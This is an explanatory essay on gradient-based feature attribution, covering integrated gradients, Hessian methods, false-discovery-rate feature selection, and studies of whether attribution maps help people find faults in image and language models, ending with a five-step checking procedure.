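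GIM assumes that any change to the input affects all the interacting attention scores, without checking which ones would actually change together. The paper calls this assumption naive, but it is difficult to check because the number of paths from a token in an early layer to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.

The evaluations also tend to measure the effect of changing several parts together. Comprehensiveness removes tokens cumulatively, and the circuit benchmark replaces all the edges outside the circuit at once. A method that perfectly predicted the effect of each single change could still do badly on both, as the actual replacements did on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5. These results therefore show that gradients rank parts poorly for joint removal, but they are weaker evidence about the editor's question.

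Researchers can measure joint changes directly if they ask a narrower question. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) study why one attention head attends to a particular token. They split the head's scores into contributions from earlier components and rank these by integrated gradients of the attention weight. Then they remove the contributions cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and recompute the weight each time until it falls below a threshold.

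The method uses the weight after the softmax because a contribution matters only if it raises a token's score relative to those of other tokens. An earlier version used a linear stand-in for attention. Measuring the actual weight, together with splitting up the contributions more precisely, made the circuits two to ten times smaller. For the name task in GPT-2, the average number of components fell from 205 to 85. The gradients only suggest an order, and the removals determine what counts as a cause. But the test covers only what the head attends to, which is one step towards the model's answer.

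### Would second derivatives help?

Gradients can vanish where larger changes to the input still matter, and one possible remedy is to look at how the gradient itself changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for language models, using the Hessian, which is the table of all second derivatives. For x² at x = 0, the gradient is zero, but the second derivative is 2, which correctly shows that moving x in either direction raises the output.

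The paper's main example is less convincing. It uses ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0), where the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero. With a baseline of (−1, −1), the ReLU is off along the whole line to the input, so integrated gradients are zero too. Yet raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

Two things weaken the example. First, the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to explain, and integrated gradients correctly assign no credit. Second, the function is flat around (0, 0), so its second derivatives there are also zero, as they were for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2.

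Pramanik and colleagues also mention smooth functions such as ln(1 + eᶻ), which is nearly flat when z is very negative. At z = −5, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.0067. If z rises to 1, the function rises by 1.31. The gradient alone gives a predicted rise of 0.04, and adding the second derivative increases this to 0.16, which still misses most of the change. The second derivative is also small for redundant attention. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the second derivative that links the two high scores has a magnitude of about 0.0017, the same as the gradient.

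HETA's reported results are nevertheless far better than those of integrated gradients. One measure of faithfulness reflects how much perturbing the input according to the attributions shifts the model's predictions. On a data set that tests whether models keep track of related words across distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3 on this measure with GPT-J, and integrated gradients scored 1.87. With Llama-3.1 70B, the scores were 9.9 and 0.13.

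Curvature can't take all the credit for this, because it is only one ingredient. HETA's score for a token is

attention flow × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × change in the prediction when the token is masked)

The last term is an ablation that measures almost the same thing as the test. Pramanik and colleagues report that removing any one of the three components makes the results worse. This suggests that curvature adds something, but a comparison with integrated gradients can't show how much.

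Another of their tests is hard to interpret. They put a passage from a story in front of a science passage that answers a question, and subtract the attribution on the story from the attribution on the relevant words. With Llama-3.1 70B, HETA scores 5.10 and integrated gradients −0.28. But according to the paper, the attributions for each paragraph add up to one, and HETA's scores are never negative, so the difference can't be more than 1, and 5.10 can't come from the definition in the main text.

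HETA also takes more time and memory than the methods it is compared with. For Llama-3.1 70B, Pramanik and colleagues computed the second derivatives in only the last six layers to reduce computation.

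## How should gradients be used when debugging a prediction?

Someone who debugs a linear model can answer several questions from one list of coefficients. In a deep network these questions can have different answers, so it helps to settle on the question before computing anything. The lender's formula, min(1, 5a) + 0.1b with income a and savings b, shows how far apart the answers can be. The applicant is again at (1, 1), and half of all applicants have incomes below 0.2:

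| Question | Suitable calculation | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which small change would move this score most? | Raw gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Which features produced this score? | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Which features do scores respond to in general? | Average gradient over all applicants | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The zero gradient for income correctly answers only the first question, and it would mislead someone asking whether the lender's model uses income at all.

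Srinivas and Fleuret distinguish local importance (the first question) from global importance (the second). They say that in practical networks, the locally important features are almost always entirely different from the globally important ones. In their example, the function equals 3x₁ + x₂ when both features are above 1, and its slopes are (1, 3) when both are at most 1. The raw gradient is (3, 1) at (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), while integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) are (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6), respectively. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the raw gradient measures local importance and integrated gradients measure global importance.

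Neither notion covers groups of features. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that people can still identify a bicycle in a photograph if any single pixel is missing, but find it much harder if a whole wheel is missing. Considering the pixels one at a time therefore doesn't reveal the wheel's importance.

The choice of method makes a large practical difference. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Someone who computes several maps and keeps the most plausible one may be choosing the method, and therefore the question it answers, to match the explanation they expected.

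### When the raw gradient is the right tool

Raw gradients are most useful for predictions near a decision threshold, where a small change can alter the outcome. Suppose the lender approves scores of 1.12 or more and the applicant scores 1.1. Dividing her shortfall by the gradient for savings gives the increase in savings she needs, 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, and raising her savings to 1.2 does bring her score to 1.12. In a two-class classifier, the softmax also shrinks gradients least near the threshold, because p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5.

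One more run of the model on the changed input is still needed to check the estimate. The estimate also describes the model, not the applicant's finances. Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient-based attributions show the effect of a real intervention only under certain assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state those assumptions. If the applicant moved borrowed money into her savings account, her score would rise, but she would be no more likely to repay.

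Gradients can also help check whether a prediction is too sensitive to small input errors. If every feature could be wrong by up to ε, the output could change by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.01 for the thermometer function a, but 2.01 for 101a − 100b, which gives the same predictions whenever the thermometers agree. The estimate fails if the gradient changes within the distance ε, so it helps to run the model on the estimated worst case, with every feature moved by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.

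### Averages over many inputs

The average gradient over many inputs can describe the model's general behavior even if the gradient at any one input is unrepresentative. In the sine example, the slope varies widely from point to point, but its average between 0 and 1 equals the function's net rise over that interval.

Dixon and Polson use derivatives in this way for stock returns. Their model has 49 factors, 19 describing the company and 30 indicating its industry sector. They study the distribution of each factor's derivative instead of a single value, and they use second derivatives to find factors that interact. (The second derivative with respect to a and b is 1 for a × b and 0 for a + b.) They require the slopes to have an upper limit, because otherwise a small change in a factor could produce a huge change in its reported importance. Derivatives are useful to asset managers who want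 to know how a predicted return would change if a company's characteristics shifted slightly. They are less useful for the sector indicators, because a company can't move slightly into another sector.

Averages can also support statistical guarantees. Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, uses gradients to select relevant features while limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. The procedure splits the data in half and trains a separate network on each half. For each feature, it adds up the gradients over all the cases in each half, which gives two sums, s₁ and s₂. It then computes

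M = ± the smaller of |s₁| and |s₂|

with a plus if the sums have the same sign and a minus if they don't. For an irrelevant feature, each sum is about as likely to be positive as negative, so M is too. A relevant feature should affect both networks in the same direction, which makes M large and positive. The number of features with M below −u therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have M above u. If 40 features are above u and 4 are below −u, the estimated false discovery rate is 4/40, or 10%. The procedure selects the features above the lowest cutoff that meets the target.

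In simulations with 500 features, half of them relevant, and a target of 10%, Sawaya found:

| Cases | Fully connected network: false discoveries | Relevant features found | LSTM: false discoveries | Relevant features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.5% | 83.0% | 10.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 18.6% | 7.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 4.0% |

The error rate stayed near or below the target, but with 500 cases the procedure found almost nothing. Sawaya notes the theory doesn't guarantee that the procedure will find the relevant features.

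The guarantee holds in the limit of very many features and requires strong assumptions. The network's first layer must be fully connected, which excludes ordinary convolutional image classifiers. The outcome must depend on the features only through relatively few weighted sums. The data must have the same distribution after any rotation that leaves those sums unchanged, which rules out discrete features and some kinds of correlation. The initial weights must be suitably random, the training schedule can't depend on the data, and the two halves must be independent. Enough features must be relevant, and their effects must be strong and mostly agree in sign between the two networks. Neighbouring pixels are correlated and word counts are discrete, so the guarantee would not cover much of the data that people explain with gradients.

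Averaging signed gradients can also hide a relevant feature. If the output is x² and the values of x are symmetric around zero, the gradient 2x averages to zero, although x alone determines the output. Averaging the gradients' magnitudes would avoid this, but magnitudes are never negative, so there would be no mismatched signs from which to estimate the number of false discoveries. The procedure doesn't protect against suppressors either. Sawaya counts a feature as relevant if it adds information about the outcome given all the other features, as the heartbeat channel in the brain-recording example does.

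### Blaming or clearing a model by mistake

A misleading gradient map can lead people to blame a model for using features it doesn't need, or to overlook features it does need. The gradient map of the reflex camera, for example, encouraged people to blame the model for using the background.

Gradients may also make a model look sound when it uses a feature it shouldn't. Suppose a model's output is min(1, 5a) + 0.1b, where a is the brightness of a hospital's tag on an X-ray and b measures damage to the knee. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0.1), so a gradient map would highlight only the knee, although the tag contributes 1.0 of the total output of 1.1. This error is usually the more dangerous one, because the faulty model goes into use.

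Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) debugged predictions more successfully by using gradients at scaled-down inputs instead of raw gradients. They took photographs for which Inception's top five labels didn't include the correct one, and made one map for the label Inception chose and another for the correct label.

One photograph contained an object for each label, and each label's map highlighted the matching object. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore suspected that Inception had recognised both objects but ranked the labels badly. Another photograph showed a cricket, which Inception classified as a mantis. The maps for the two labels were largely similar, and the one for "mantis" highlighted the cricket. The researchers suspected a more serious fault in how the network recognises a mantis.

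These suspicions are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test them. In the photograph with two objects, one could cover the object that Inception named and see whether the correct label becomes the top prediction. The cricket example is weaker evidence, because the maps show gradients of softmax probabilities without their signs. With only two classes, one probability would be 1 minus the other, so their gradients would be exact opposites and the two maps would be identical whatever the network had learned. With Inception's 1,000 classes the overlap is smaller, but a map for "cricket" can still highlight evidence for "mantis".

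The third case concerns W1N2, another network for predicting whether molecules are active. In one molecule, the carbon atoms at positions 2, 3, 14, 15 and 16 all had an integrated-gradients attribution of 0.0043, even though the carbon at position 3 is bonded to an oxygen and the one at position 2 is not. Sundararajan and colleagues traced the problem to the architecture. Convolution layers combine information about neighbouring atoms, and W1N2 had only one, which wasn't enough, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically to the output.

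The diagnosis is more convincing than those for the photographs, because it follows from how the network is built. W1N2 was accurate despite the missing step, so accuracy alone would not have exposed it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that an atom's type and bonds already reveal most of what its neighbours are, in which case a much simpler model that just counts atoms might do equally well. Raw gradients might also have exposed the missing step, since atoms that play identical roles in the formula have identical gradients. The discovery depended on the researchers knowing enough chemistry to expect different numbers.

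### Which faults do people find with attribution maps?

In these cases, experts who had developed the method read the maps. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested attribution methods more systematically by deliberately building faults into image classifiers.

To make a network rely on backgrounds, researchers trained it to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird was in front of the sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds containing no animal with 97% accuracy. Most of the feature-importance maps, including those of raw gradients, put a lot of weight on the background, so they did reveal this fault.

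Attribution maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled image with those from a network trained on the correct label. All methods scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. In the tests of accidentally reset weights, guided backpropagation and several similar methods barely reacted to changes in the higher layers, as earlier randomisation tests had also found.

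The maps also did little to show when a network received the wrong kind of input. Adebayo and colleagues put pictures of clothing into a network trained on handwritten digits and compared its raw-gradient maps with those from a network trained on clothing. The maps look alike to a person, with a visual similarity of 0.70, but they rank the pixels in unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of 0.001.

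They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Model | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
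| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People most firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, even though the maps were nearly useless for finding that fault. They mostly said they had noticed wrong predictions. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the maps did contain evidence of the fault, but people were less sure what to do with it, and some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely more on maps when they can't easily judge the predictions themselves.

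The researchers in that study knew which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the case where the user doesn't know, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a network as relying on this signal if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the altered class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

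They then compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. These are the similarities for raw gradients on images that contain the tag:

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as much when the network ignores it as when the network uses it, and for dogs they highlight it slightly more when it is ignored. An engineer who sees a bright tag on a map therefore has little reason to conclude that the network uses it. Blur was even harder to detect, and none of the methods did so reliably.

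The evidence about unknown signals is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on images without the tag, because an engineer who doesn't know about the tag might see only those. For raw gradients, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42, roughly what the researchers call weak. The maps differed, but the researchers concluded that the difference would not alert anyone to the tag. To interpret these values, we would need to know how similar the maps of two normal networks are.

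Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise these similarity scores on related grounds. In one test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. As an alternative, they trained 100 networks with an artificial signal and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it. On new networks, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

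So the maps contain information about the fault, though often in a form that people can't see. This doesn't quite show that maps can reveal unknown signals, because the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same artificial signal, and an engineer with one suspicious network has no such set of examples.

The 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues also includes a study of 200 people, which tested SmoothGrad but not raw gradients. For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned about possible signals. SmoothGrad seems to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and used a method that measures a network's reliance on a concept the user names in advance, such as "tag".

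More recent work suggests some reasons for these results. In a large experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), none of the attribution methods tested helped people understand a model's failures. The paper suggests that the maps show where a network detects something but not what it detects, which is a problem when the classes look alike in the highlighted regions. This fits the cricket example, where both maps pointed to the same insect. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), heatmaps are also hard to interpret when concepts overlap in the image, as background texture and an overall colour cast do. It recommends grouping many images by their attributions in a deeper layer, where such concepts are easier to separate.

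*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction back to regions of particular training images, and reports that this reveals shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods miss. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students looked at raw-gradient maps from networks with ordinary and adversarial training, and rated whether each map gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. These ratings are a reasonable measure of satisfaction, but they can't show whether the maps help people find faults, because someone can be satisfied with the map of a faulty model.

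### A check in five steps

When someone suspects that a prediction depends on a particular visible signal, such as a tag in the image, the 2022 paper recommends computing attributions for inputs that contain the signal and for the class associated with it. An attribution map can highlight a tag that the network ignores, so a safer test, which requires no map, is to add the tag to other images and count how often the prediction changes.

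For a single surprising prediction without a specific suspect, these steps catch most of the failures that can make a ranking of features misleading:

1. Add up the attributions and compare the total with the change in output between baseline and input. A gap reveals credit lost to saturation or to the constant term, or too few steps in an integral. A matching total doesn't rule out errors that cancel.

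2. Move from the baseline to the input in about 20 steps, and plot both the output and the average magnitude of the gradient. If the output is flat near the input, the raw gradient is a poor guide to what produced it. The gradient's magnitude then distinguishes slopes that have shrunk from large slopes that cancel.

3. Remove the top features one at a time, then together, and do the same for a few features that the map ranks low. If the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, some features are redundant or back each other up. If it is smaller, some features probably work only in combination. A large loss from a low-ranked feature means that the map missed it. It helps to repeat this with another replacement value, in case the model is reacting to an unnatural input.

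4. Recompute the attributions for the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its closest rival. Features that drop down the ranking were raising both logits and didn't help the network choose between the classes. If the ranking changes a lot, repeat the earlier steps with this difference as the output.

5. Add slight noise to the input several times and recompute the ranking. If the ranking changes while the output barely does, the gradient is varying over distances too small to matter, and an average over the noisy copies is a better guide. The noise should be about as large as the changes one wants to explain.
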